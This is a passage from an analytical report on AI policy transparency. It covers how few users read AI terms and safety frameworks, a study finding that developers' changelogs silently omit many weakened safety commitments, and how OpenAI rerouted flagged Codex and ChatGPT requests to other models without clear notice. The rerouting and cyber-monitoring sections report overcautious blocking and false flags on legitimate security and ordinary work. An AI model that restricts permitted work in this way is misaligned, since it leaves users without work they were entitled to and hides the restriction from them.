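The participants often judged a tool by its popularity instead. Fourteen of them had chosen a tool largely because it was popular, and ten of those took its popularity as a sign that it would protect their data. One man felt fairly safe with a tool as widely used as ChatGPT, because anything that went wrong for him would go wrong for everyone else too. This reasoning is partly right, because a well-known company gets more attention from journalists and regulators and has more business to lose. But users can't tell from a tool's popularity whether the company trains its models on their conversations or lets its staff read them.

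We can't estimate from these numbers what share of all chatbot users read official documents. Even if Cao and colleagues had chosen their 21 participants at random, 15 out of 21 would be consistent with a true share of about 50% to 86%. But the participants had joined a website for research volunteers and agreed to a 45- to 60-minute Zoom session, so they may be more patient and more interested in AI than most people.

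They were certainly heavier users, as 18 of the 21 used their favourite tool at least once a day. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults and found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily, or only around half of chatbot users. The interviewers also asked participants directly which sources they had consulted about security and privacy, and some may have wanted to seem careful. The interviews are more useful for learning why people stop reading, or what they rely on instead, than for counting readers.

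A larger survey measured what people knew rather than what they had read. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* asked 1,944 American adults in June 2026 whether they knew six facts about AI chats, including that a company's employees can review them and that employers can access work accounts. It found that 43% knew none of the six, as did a third of self-described active AI users. Only 25% knew that courts and law enforcement can subpoena AI chats.

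DuckDuckGo's respondents came from a commercial online panel, balanced for age, gender and region but not chosen at random. The company sells a chatbot service that it advertises as more private than its rivals, so it benefits if people worry about the privacy of their chats. But the way it asked the question might well have made people look better informed than they were, since it is easy to claim you already knew something after being told it is true.

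Few people seem to discuss these subjects unprompted. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) examined about 2.5 million posts from the largest Reddit forum on ChatGPT, dating from December 2022 to July 2024. A language model trained for the purpose identified 30,240 of them, or 1.2%, as being about security or privacy. Of these, 11.1% asked for more transparency or control over data. People who post on a forum aren't typical users, and someone can worry about privacy without writing about it, so this is at most a sign that the subject isn't a main concern for most users.

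None of these studies measured how many people open a safety framework or a system card. Cao and colleagues describe system cards and similar documents as aimed at experts, and few of the interview questions would have led anyone to mention them. Ordinary users probably read frameworks even less than terms of service, because they don't have to agree to a framework and may not know one exists. Each developer could check its website records to see how many people opened its framework's page and roughly how long they stayed.

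### How long would it take to read everything?

A conscientious user of an AI product has more to read than the NameDrop students did. Besides the terms and privacy policy, there is a usage policy, and she would also need to read the safety framework to learn what the developer has promised to do about severe risks.

Suppose that a developer's terms and privacy policy are as long as NameDrop's, its usage policy has 1,500 words, and its framework has 30 pages of 400 words each. A user reading 250 words per minute would need about 17 minutes for the terms, 32 for the privacy policy, 6 for the usage policy and 48 for the framework, or an hour and 43 minutes in total. Real documents may be much longer or shorter. If she spent only the two minutes or so that NameDrop's readers spent on their two documents, she would get through about 2% of the set.

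The estimate is also probably too low for a given word count, because 250 words per minute is a speed for ordinary prose. Somebody reading about capability thresholds for the first time will often have to stop and look things up. The estimate also leaves out the system card and any other AI products she uses.

A user can learn what matters to her without reading every page. If she wants to know whether staff can read her conversations, she might find the answer in a minute with a search. But she has to know what to look for, and nobody would have searched NameDrop's terms for a clause about their first-born child.

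### Do better notices help?

Making the documents more prominent would be the easiest remedy, but *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) used software shoppers' browsing records to show that prominence made almost no difference to how many people read a licence. The few who did read it were equally likely to buy the product whether the terms were fair or one-sided.

The second result is perhaps more discouraging for supporters of disclosure. Even if a developer could persuade many more people to read its terms, they might accept whatever the terms said. Still, a software buyer who accepts a bad warranty gives up something she will probably never need, and people might react more strongly to a rule that affects what they do every day.

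Bakos and colleagues concluded in 2014 that shoppers could get to a licence easily enough, and that the main obstacle was reading and understanding it. If they are right, simplifying documents should help more than making them more prominent. Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested this in a survey experiment, *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). Lawmakers and interest groups had developed "best practice" techniques for presenting privacy notices clearly. Some commentators had gone further and proposed short warning boxes that would mention only the practices people would least expect.

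The researchers varied how they presented a privacy notice and compared how people responded. Among other things, they measured how willing people were to disclose personal information, according to an early abstract in barnoldlaw's *Privacy Boilerplate* (2015). They found that "none of the simplification techniques help inform respondents or affect their behavior", as quoted in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), a post by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

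Ben-Shahar and Chilton sent colleagues a draft of their paper before collecting any data, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. They anticipated that readers might suspect them of finding what they were looking for, because Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book on the failure of mandatory disclosure. Sharing the draft first made it harder to adjust the design or the argument to suit the results, which is a good reason to take the finding seriously.

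The result is fairly directly relevant to AI privacy notices meant to make users more cautious. For example, a developer might tell users that its staff can review their conversations, hoping that they will leave out names or medical details. Ben-Shahar and Chilton measured a similar kind of caution and found that simpler notices didn't increase it. The result is less relevant to notices with a different purpose, such as explaining how to appeal an account suspension. People would look for that information when they needed it, and they would have a strong reason to read it.

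In testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) went further, saying that simplified privacy disclosures would change neither what consumers do nor what companies do. The experiment supports the claim about consumers. It doesn't test the claim about companies, because a company might change a practice to avoid describing it plainly, even if its customers would never read the description.

Other researchers have been more hopeful about presentation. In a technical report for the British government, the Behavioural Insights Team cited earlier work suggesting that people can understand terms and privacy policies better if companies present them well. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a clearer document can help the people who read it without attracting new readers, and someone can understand a notice and still want the product. Whether a notice has worked depends on whether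 the developer wanted to attract readers, improve their understanding or change their decisions.

### What users ask for

Cao and colleagues also asked their 21 participants to design a better way for an AI tool to present its security and privacy practices. Twenty sketched screens they would like to see before and after they started using the tool, and the researchers sorted the ideas into five dimensions.

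| Dimension | What it means | Examples from the sketches | How many asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | whether the information is fixed or users can ask questions about it | a label to check at a glance; an AI tool that answers privacy questions | all 20 included something fixed; 8 wanted something interactive |
| Granularity | how much detail to give | a short summary before sign-up; detailed permissions afterwards | 7 of 20 wanted finer control over permissions |
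| Explainability and reflectiveness | whether users learn what a setting does and can think again | a brief explanation of a choice, then a chance to confirm or change it | 8 of 20 |
| Findability | how easily users can locate information and controls | a privacy icon or a separate privacy section | 9 of 20 |
| Timing | when the information appears, and how often | a warning at each launch; a banner showing whether training is on | no count reported |

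People said they wanted these things, but the researchers say nobody has tested whether they would work. The researchers built a prototype combining some of the ideas, but only as an illustration. People asked to sketch a screen are also likely to propose changes to screens. Marotta-Wurgler's results give reason to doubt especially the ideas for making things easier to find, since making licences more prominent attracted almost no additional readers. A privacy icon could still help somebody who has already decided to change a setting and can't find it.

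Timing may be more promising, because people use the same chatbot for both trivial and sensitive tasks, such as finding a recipe and preparing a lawsuit, more often than with most tools. Ten of the 21 participants felt uneasy about using AI tools for sensitive purposes, and one worried that an opposing party could get hold of a law firm's strategy. A privacy policy that she skimmed at sign-up, perhaps a year earlier, wouldn't help her much when she had a sensitive document to upload. If the tool told her then who could see the document, she could use that information to decide whether to upload it.

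People stop noticing warnings they see too often. One participant wanted a warning every time he opened the app, like the label on a packet of cigarettes or the message on a car's screen when the engine starts. He said the car's warning goes away once you hit "OK", and researchers worry that people will dismiss repeated notices in the same way. People might take longer to get used to a warning that appeared only before a risky action, since they would see it less often. But the developer would have to decide which actions were risky and examine what people were doing to know when to show the warning.

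More detailed controls can also give people a false sense of safety, which leads them to disclose more, according to earlier research cited by Cao and colleagues. They therefore recommend that companies make the default settings safe and offer further detail to those who want it. This seems right, given how few people read notices, because a safe default protects users without their having to read or act on one.

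An AI tool that answers questions about the policies could cut the reading time from hours to minutes, and two participants were already using AI to summarise privacy documents. However, a summary may leave out the one clause that matters to a particular user, who would have to read the original to notice. A user who asks the developer's own chatbot is also relying on the developer's product to describe its practices.

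Eight of the 21 participants doubted that the available information on security and privacy was credible. One man had looked through the privacy settings in ChatGPT and some of those in Copilot, and said he didn't have "a lot of faith in those toggle switches". Another couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had obeyed his instruction to disregard earlier sessions. Both men understood what the company claimed but wanted to know whether it was true, so neither needed a shorter notice. Four participants asked for independent evaluations of companies' practices, and one suggested a system like organic food certification, involving both the government and private inspectors.

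## Can a user tell when a policy has changed?

Someone who read a developer's safety framework in 2025 may still be relying on a promise that the developer has since dropped. She is more likely to check the developer's own summary of the changes than to compare the old and new versions line by line. In the first study to measure how complete these summaries are, they clearly identified only 36% of the important changes. Developers tend to give more warning when they change the contracts and rules that bind users, though users may not see the warning unless they look for it.

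### Counting silent changes

For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about its revisions, such as a changelog, blog post or marked-up copy. Seven of the developers had issued at least two versions. Zhu traced twelve revisions in full, comparing each version with the next.

Zhu counted commitments, which are statements that the developer will do something, at any strength from "must" to "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. Commitments that appeared only in the newer version counted as additions. If a change strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another,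 Zhu recorded a weakening.

A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds the developer, what the developer will disclose, or what happens after a given result. Rewording or swapping one illustrative example for another doesn't count. But dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" is material, because the developer had promised to cover everything on the list.

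Zhu then classed each change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn which commitment had changed and in what direction. If the account identified the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not how it had changed, the change was partly announced. Otherwise it was silent. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. Zhu counted this as partly announced because the changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence", so readers could learn that the timing had changed but not that the discussions might become less frequent.

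The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account doesn't identify. Suppose a revision has *A* announced changes, *P* partly announced and *S* silent, so that the total is *M* = *A* + *P* + *S*. There are two versions of the rate:

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

A vague mention counts as no mention in the strict rate but as a mention in the lenient rate. The two rates differ by *P*/*M*, the share of changes that the developer mentioned only vaguely.

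### What developers left out

Developers published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 252 were silent on the strict reading and 118 on the lenient one.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
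| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
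| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves them out of the rates because there was nothing to check, and this makes the industry look somewhat better. If we count xAI's 88 material changes as silent, the strict rate rises to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

The rates also leave out cases where a developer replaced a file without giving it a new version number, of which Zhu found nine. Most only fixed typos, links and the like, but in March 2025 Meta made two material changes to a framework it still called version 1.1. One deleted "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covered, so it covered only models that exceed the current frontier.

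Developers that listed more separate items in their accounts tended to leave a smaller share of changes unmentioned (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 would mean that the share always fell as the number of items rose). The correlation with the account's word count was weaker, at −0.24. With only eight revisions, both figures are very imprecise.

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict reading, 70% of these weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind had defined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 dropped both the number and the dates, but the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, which would lead most readers to expect more precise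 ones.

Zhu doesn't claim that companies hide the changes that make them look bad, since changelog writers may just be keener to describe what they have added. The difference also nearly disappears on the lenient reading, where 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Developers therefore mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about weakenings.

Much of the strict gap also comes from a single revision, Google DeepMind's 3.0 to 3.1, in which the company clearly announced eight of the ten strengthenings but none of the six weakenings. Without that revision, the figures are 69% and 59%. The gap is probably real, since it points the same way in seven of the eight revisions, but it may well be smaller than in the headline figures.

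Developers can plainly describe how they have weakened a policy. Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta described the change in one line of its changelog: "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'"

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

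The revision with the most material changes was version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training a model that needed its stricter "ASL-3" security standard until the standard was in place. Version 3.0 replaced this with a conditional promise. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

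Of the 86 material changes, Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 58/86, or 67%. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 27/86, or 31%. Fifty-six of the changes weakened, removed or relocated an existing commitment, four strengthened one, and 26 were additions.

Anthropic did announce arguably the most important change, the end of its promise to pause, in a blog post explaining that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". The silent revision rate can't reflect the importance of this change because it gives every material change the same weight.

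But the same reader would not have learned that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its baseline, or that its commitments on security audits now remained only in a separate compliance document, in a less specific form. Anthropic disclosed other changes only in part. For example, it gave the new schedule for its risk reports but didn't mention that it had abandoned a rule requiring a fresh assessment once a model had advanced by the equivalent of four times the computing power. Its account of the revision was 14,274 words long, nearly an hour's reading at 250 words per minute, so it had room for these points.

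### Why a marked-up copy scores zero

Anthropic did not publish a redline, a marked-up copy showing every change to the text, with version 3.0 of the policy, but it has published one with five other revisions. Because a redline includes every material change, Zhu gives it a silent revision rate of zero by definition.

Zhu tested this on the revision of Anthropic's policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, which covered 61 commitments and made five material changes. The redline marked all five. Anthropic also published a changelog and a version-history entry, but someone who read only those would have missed two of the changes on a strict reading, or one on a lenient reading.

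The zero is slightly generous, because a redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment. For two of the five changes, Anthropic didn't state the direction anywhere. Zhu's strict test requires a direction, so a changelog with the same gap would have lost marks. A careful reader can work out the direction, but only by comparing the two wordings herself. That was manageable for version 3.1, where the redline had only 15 marked passages, six of them editorial. For a rewrite as extensive as 3.0, a redline might mark nearly every line and help very little.

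Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction. California requires developers to justify material changes, and the European Code requires a changelog, but a developer can satisfy both without identifying every commitment it has changed.

### How reliable the figures are

Zhu designed the study, wrote the rules and made the final decision on disputed cases, and no other person checked the coding. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of coding, and the other coders were also versions of Claude. Their agreement suggests that the rules are clear enough to apply consistently, but people might read the documents differently. Using Claude to judge Anthropic's own disclosures is also a little awkward, although Zhu published the texts and codes so that others can check them.

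The coders agreed well on which changes were material, but much less well on whether the developer had announced them. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. By convention, a score below 0.667 is too low even for tentative conclusions. On a sample of 50 commitments, two Claude models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes on materiality, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

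This affects the strict rate only modestly. On the sample, the two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's. The lenient rate has been much less stable. It fell from 53% in an earlier round of coding to 30% after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases and decided that many changes coded as silent had been partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The two models agreed with the final codes on 94% of the sampled cases when the choice was between silent and not silent, so 30% is probably closer to the truth than 53%.

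The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. If a developer changes three related commitments and mentions only the general subject, Zhu counts three changes. Counting by section instead, so that a single clear announcement is enough for the whole section, lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Nobody has applied the same method to other standards, such as a bank's lending rules or a hospital's safety procedures, so it is unclear whether a rate of 64% is typical of organisations that revise long documents or unusually bad. Either way, readers who rely on developers' summaries will miss many changes.

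### Before and after SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Zhu compared the revisions before and after that date. On the strict reading, 92 of 153 material changes (60%) were silent in the three earlier revisions, compared with 160 of 239 (67%) in the five later ones.

These figures don't show that the law made developers less open, or that it had no effect. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, so the comparison is partly between different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups, and Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. There is also no group of similar developers outside the law to show what would have happened without it. And because SB 53 requires developers to give the reasons for a change rather than a list of changes, there was little reason to expect the rate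 to fall.

### Notice of changes to the terms

Users have more at stake when a developer changes its terms of service or usage policy, because they can lose their accounts for breaking the new rules. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the consumer terms of six services (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT) as presented to customers in the European Union on 6 November 2025. Two people answered the same 59 questions about each service's documents, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them resolve their 86 disagreements.

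All six providers reserved the right to change their terms at any time but promised consumers 30 days to accept the new ones or leave. All six also said they could change the service without notice. None clearly described the features a customer was getting, so a customer would find it hard to prove that she had lost one. Customers outside Europe and Britain may be entitled to less, since OpenAI promises its users there notice only of materially adverse changes.

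Many of the changes users notice are changes to the service, such as GPT-6 Astra's refusals of cybersecurity work, and a promise to give notice of new terms wouldn't cover them. Pandit and colleagues also studied only what the providers promised, so their work doesn't show how many users received or saw the notices.

### How Anthropic announced its new usage policy

Anthropic's announcement of its latest usage policy is a fairly careful example. The policy is part of the company's contract with individual users, according to its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Anthropic announced the new version on 8 October 2026 in a blog post, *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), 35 days before it took effect on 12 November. The company summarised the changes and said that most of them were "intended to clarify existing rules".

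Rijo (2026) compared the policy's old and new wording in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, an article for a marketing news site.

| Subject | From 15 September 2025 | From 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic may act against a user | "If we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy" | "If we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy" |
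| What it may do | throttle, suspend or terminate access | any of these, or warn the user or limit access |
| Blocked answers | Anthropic may block or change outputs when a request breaks the rules | a block does not by itself indicate a violation |
| Political campaigns | ban on personalised targeting based on individual profiles or data | no blanket ban |
| Automatically generated content for publication | high-risk, so it needs human review and disclosure of AI use | no longer on the high-risk list |

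The first change will probably matter to the most people, because Anthropic can now suspend someone before it has established that she broke a rule. Anthropic may always have done this in practice, since monitoring software can rarely be certain, in which case the new wording is more accurate. But a user who relied on the old wording would have thought she had more protection. A lower threshold like this would count as material under Zhu's method if the method covered usage policies.

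Other changes help users. The policy now states that getting a refusal doesn't mean a user has broken the rules. The earlier ban on personalised political targeting could have blocked harmless work such as translating voter guides, according to Engadget's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026). Deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data remain forbidden, as Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* (2026) notes.

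Anthropic makes it fairly easy to check what changed. Its *Usage Policy* (2026) has the effective date at the top and a link to the previous version. The company also keeps older versions online, such as its *Usage Policy* (2024), labeled as replaced by a newer version. A user who knows about the revision can therefore compare the documents herself, as Rijo did.

It is unclear whether Anthropic also emailed its users or showed them a notice in Claude. It can reach them when it needs an answer. In August 2025, it required Claude's individual users to choose by 28 September whether it could use their data for training, as Çıtak (2025) reported in *Claude users must opt out of data training before Sept 28 deadline*. However, Anthropic could introduce a new usage policy without a response from users.

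Even an email to every account holder would miss some people the policy covers, because the new version explicitly applies to end users of deployers' products, who may not have an Anthropic account.

Many people probably heard about the policy from the press, if at all. Engadget and Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* both led with a new ban on cruelty towards Anthropic's models, which the company says it will apply only in extreme cases. Anyone who read only the headlines would have learned about this ban, but not that Anthropic could now suspend their account on suspicion.

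### Outside monitors

Some organisations track changes to these documents for users. The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. ConductAtlas, a commercial service, covers 343 platforms and checks for changes daily where it can. It keeps a copy of each version with a digital fingerprint, so anyone can later confirm the copy is unaltered.

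ConductAtlas detected Anthropic's new usage policy in October, well before it took effect. But an AI model writes its summaries, and no person reads them before publication. The summary of changes included Anthropic's new power to warn users but omitted the shift from learning of a violation to suspecting one. It also listed throttling as new, although the old policy already allowed it.

ConductAtlas' other alerts on Anthropic vary in usefulness. In March 2026, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded that Anthropic had shortened a heading from "Anthropic Usage Policy" to "Usage Policy", and correctly rated the change as trivial. A week earlier, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) logged a change to the acceptable use rules with a highly negative effect on users. But the rules had stayed the same, and the version history that Rijo gives has no new text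 between September 2025 and November 2026. The alert was about a different, though important, event: the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Monitors like these are probably better at preserving old versions than at explaining what changed. Saved copies are useful because developers don't always keep old versions online. Anthropic published a changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document that took over its security-audit commitments, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions. Readers could check the changelog only if somebody had saved copies of those versions.

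## Are users told when a policy is applied to them?

A user can't tell from reading a policy whether the developer has applied it to her. Developers have generally published, somewhere, that they refuse some requests, switch models, restrict accounts, read conversations and report some people to the police, but they have been much less consistent about telling the people affected when they do so. In the two best-documented cases of switching models, OpenAI had announced the practice in advance, but users worked out for themselves that it was happening to them, and clearer labels came later.

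### Refusals and partial answers

A user can see a refusal but may not learn the reason for it. The model may have followed a usage policy, applied extra caution that the developer adopted because of a dangerous ability, or misread the request. Anthropic now says that a refusal doesn't necessarily mean a violation, which may reassure her without explaining why the model refused her request.

Partial answers are harder to notice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to answer high-risk security questions as helpfully as it can while leaving out the risky information. Someone who asks how to test a server might therefore get a competent answer with a step missing, and could easily assume it was complete unless the model mentioned the omission.

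An answer may also depend on something the user wrote in an earlier conversation. OpenAI has developed "safety summaries" for ChatGPT, which are short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They could help the model recognise a danger that no single conversation reveals. But a user who gets an oddly guarded reply to an innocent question would struggle to guess that something she wrote last week caused it.

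### How Codex users discovered they were using a different model

Codex is OpenAI's tool for writing software, which programmers use through a command line, an app or an extension to their code editor. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a new model for it, GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). According to the system card, however, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule that out.

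One of these safeguards was software that looked for requests with signs of risky security work and rerouted some of them to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber abilities. OpenAI disclosed this on launch day, but not where most programmers would see it. The system card mentions "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". OpenAI was vaguer in a shorter launch post, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which warned that people doing security work "may be impacted by these mitigations".

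A week later, on 12 February, a user asked in *Ask HN*, a thread on the technology forum Hacker News, whether OpenAI was silently sending GPT-5.3-Codex users to GPT-5.2. He posted his own log, which listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. The model's name was visible in the logs, but a programmer would have little reason to read them unless she already suspected something. One participant said that the switch had returned even though he had verified his identity with OpenAI, and that by then he could spot it quickly from the quality of the answers.

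OpenAI began the rerouting before it added notices. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user pasted what appears to be a company statement that it planned to notify people of the rerouting in every version of Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, an undated help page, states that the latest test version of the command-line tool now showed a message and that all other versions would do so "in the next few days". *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, reports that by 30 April users could see a notice in the command-line tool or the app. OpenAI therefore probably made notices generally available in the product between one and twelve weeks after the launch.

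OpenAI seems to have planned clearer notice for businesses that used the model through its API. The same forum user quoted a passage under which OpenAI might temporarily revoke a customer's access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the customer's requests would then return an error naming the cyber policy. The passage is probably genuine, because OpenAI uses nearly the same wording on a later page for these customers. Such an error interrupts the customer's work but is noticed at once, whereas a subscriber whose requests went to GPT-5.2 could keep working for days without realising that anything had changed.

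### How many people OpenAI wrongly flagged

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many users it rerouted, or what share it rerouted by mistake. It wrote on its help page that it expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". Vaughan points to dozens of complaints about false alarms on GitHub, where programmers report faults in Codex. Those complaints come only from people who noticed the switch and reported it, and some of them may have been wrong about the cause.

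The system card has one relevant measurement, from a test of the monitoring software. When the software flagged a user's request as high-risk, it was right 37.1% of the time, and when it flagged a response from the model, it was right 24.1% of the time. Most of its flags in this test were false alarms. But OpenAI built the test from difficult examples, including borderline cases and ones that had fooled an earlier version, so these figures don't measure how often the software was wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests.

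Even if the software flagged very little traffic, most of what it flagged could have been harmless. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are high-risk, and the software flags 800 of those along with 0.5% of the harmless requests, which is 4,995. Flagged requests would make up about 0.6% of the traffic, but 86% of them would be mistakes. These numbers are invented, but they show why a flagged user can't tell from OpenAI's phrase whether the flag was right.

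The software can also correctly flag a request from a user who has done nothing wrong. The monitoring should detect work like that of a consultant who attacks a client's network, with permission, to find its weak points. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring would probably flag "important and valuable uses". A count of the software's errors would not include this consultant, though she has as much reason to complain as someone flagged for ordinary web development.

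OpenAI gave both of them two options. They could report a mistake through a feedback command in Codex or join Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which users verify their identity to keep the stronger model. The feedback command is closer to an appeal, but OpenAI's help page includes no promise of a reply and no deadline for one. Verification may restore access faster, but it requires the user to hand over proof of her identity and doesn't settle whether the flag was a mistake.

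OpenAI initially checked whole accounts, so a flagged programmer could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex even for work unrelated to security. It planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, partly because it recognised that Trusted Access wouldn't suit everyone. In April, Vaughan reported that repeated flags could still lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests until the user joined the programme or the restriction lapsed.

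### ChatGPT's sensitive conversations

OpenAI had reason to expect complaints about unlabelled switches, because it had received many the previous autumn. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would route sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Reece (2025), a blogger who welcomed the change, quoted the part that mattered most to subscribers, that OpenAI would do this "regardless of which model a person first selected".

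The announcement made clear that OpenAI might override users' choice of model, but many subscribers evidently hadn't read it or hadn't connected it with what they later saw. According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an independent analysis by lex-au without peer review, a user published evidence on 27 September that ChatGPT was sending some messages to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety. "Previously undisclosed" is only partly right, because OpenAI had disclosed that it would reroute people, though apparently not that it would use this particular model.

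Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley said that OpenAI had started testing the system, which switched models one message at a time, and that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked." He said the system covered "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder pointed out is much broader than acute distress. A person grieving for a pet might not have expected the September announcement to apply to her.

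Telling users only when they ask is a weak form of notice. A subscriber must suspect a switch before she can ask about it, and the answer may be out of date by her next message because the system decides separately for each one. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users had no way to turn the system off and that it was "not particularly clear when the switches happen". In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, one user claimed that the screen still showed GPT-4o, the older model he had chosen, while GPT-5 was answering.

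OpenAI later labelled some answers "Used GPT-5" and published a help article on why people might see the label. It doesn't seem to have been very visible. A user in another forum thread, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, said that on a computer it appeared only when he held the cursor over a small icon, and that he couldn't see it at all in the mobile app. He was also convinced that OpenAI was rerouting ordinary conversations to save money, and he offered screenshots as proof, but they couldn't have shown OpenAI's motive. If the label had given the reason for each switch, he could at least have disputed that reason.

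OpenAI may well have been right that some people in distress needed a different model. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update to the default model, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, had reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. The 65–80% figure is OpenAI's own, and it measures the effect of the update, not of rerouting. But even if rerouting helped just as much, OpenAI could have given users both the better answer and a visible label.

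### Restricted and suspended accounts

OpenAI can also act against a whole account. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it described a strike system that tracks each account's risk over time, with experts reviewing some cases. Depending on the product and the circumstances, OpenAI may warn the user, restrict her access to advanced cyber abilities, or suspend or ban her. The thresholds differ between products and change over time, so a user can't tell from the system card how close she is to losing her account.

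These penalties differ in how obvious they are to the user. A warning notifies her directly, and she will discover a suspension when she next tries to log in. A restriction can be much harder to notice, because the account still works and she may think the model is just less capable than she expected. OpenAI's description of the strikes doesn't mention telling users each time they receive one. If users don't hear about early strikes, they can't correct a misunderstanding before later ones have consequences.

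To appeal effectively, a suspended user needs to know which rule the developer thinks she broke and roughly when. Suppose OpenAI suspends a teacher who has used ChatGPT for lesson plans, a short story about a murder and questions about her home network. If the notice mentions only a violation of the usage policies, she has to guess which of these uses to defend. OpenAI could tell her the category, such as cyber abuse, and the date of the conversation without revealing how it detected the suspected violation.

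Appeals are even harder for people who use a model through a deployer's product. If OpenAI restricts a user there, she may not have an OpenAI account, so she would probably complain to the deployer, which might not know the reason for the restriction.

### Human review and reports to the police

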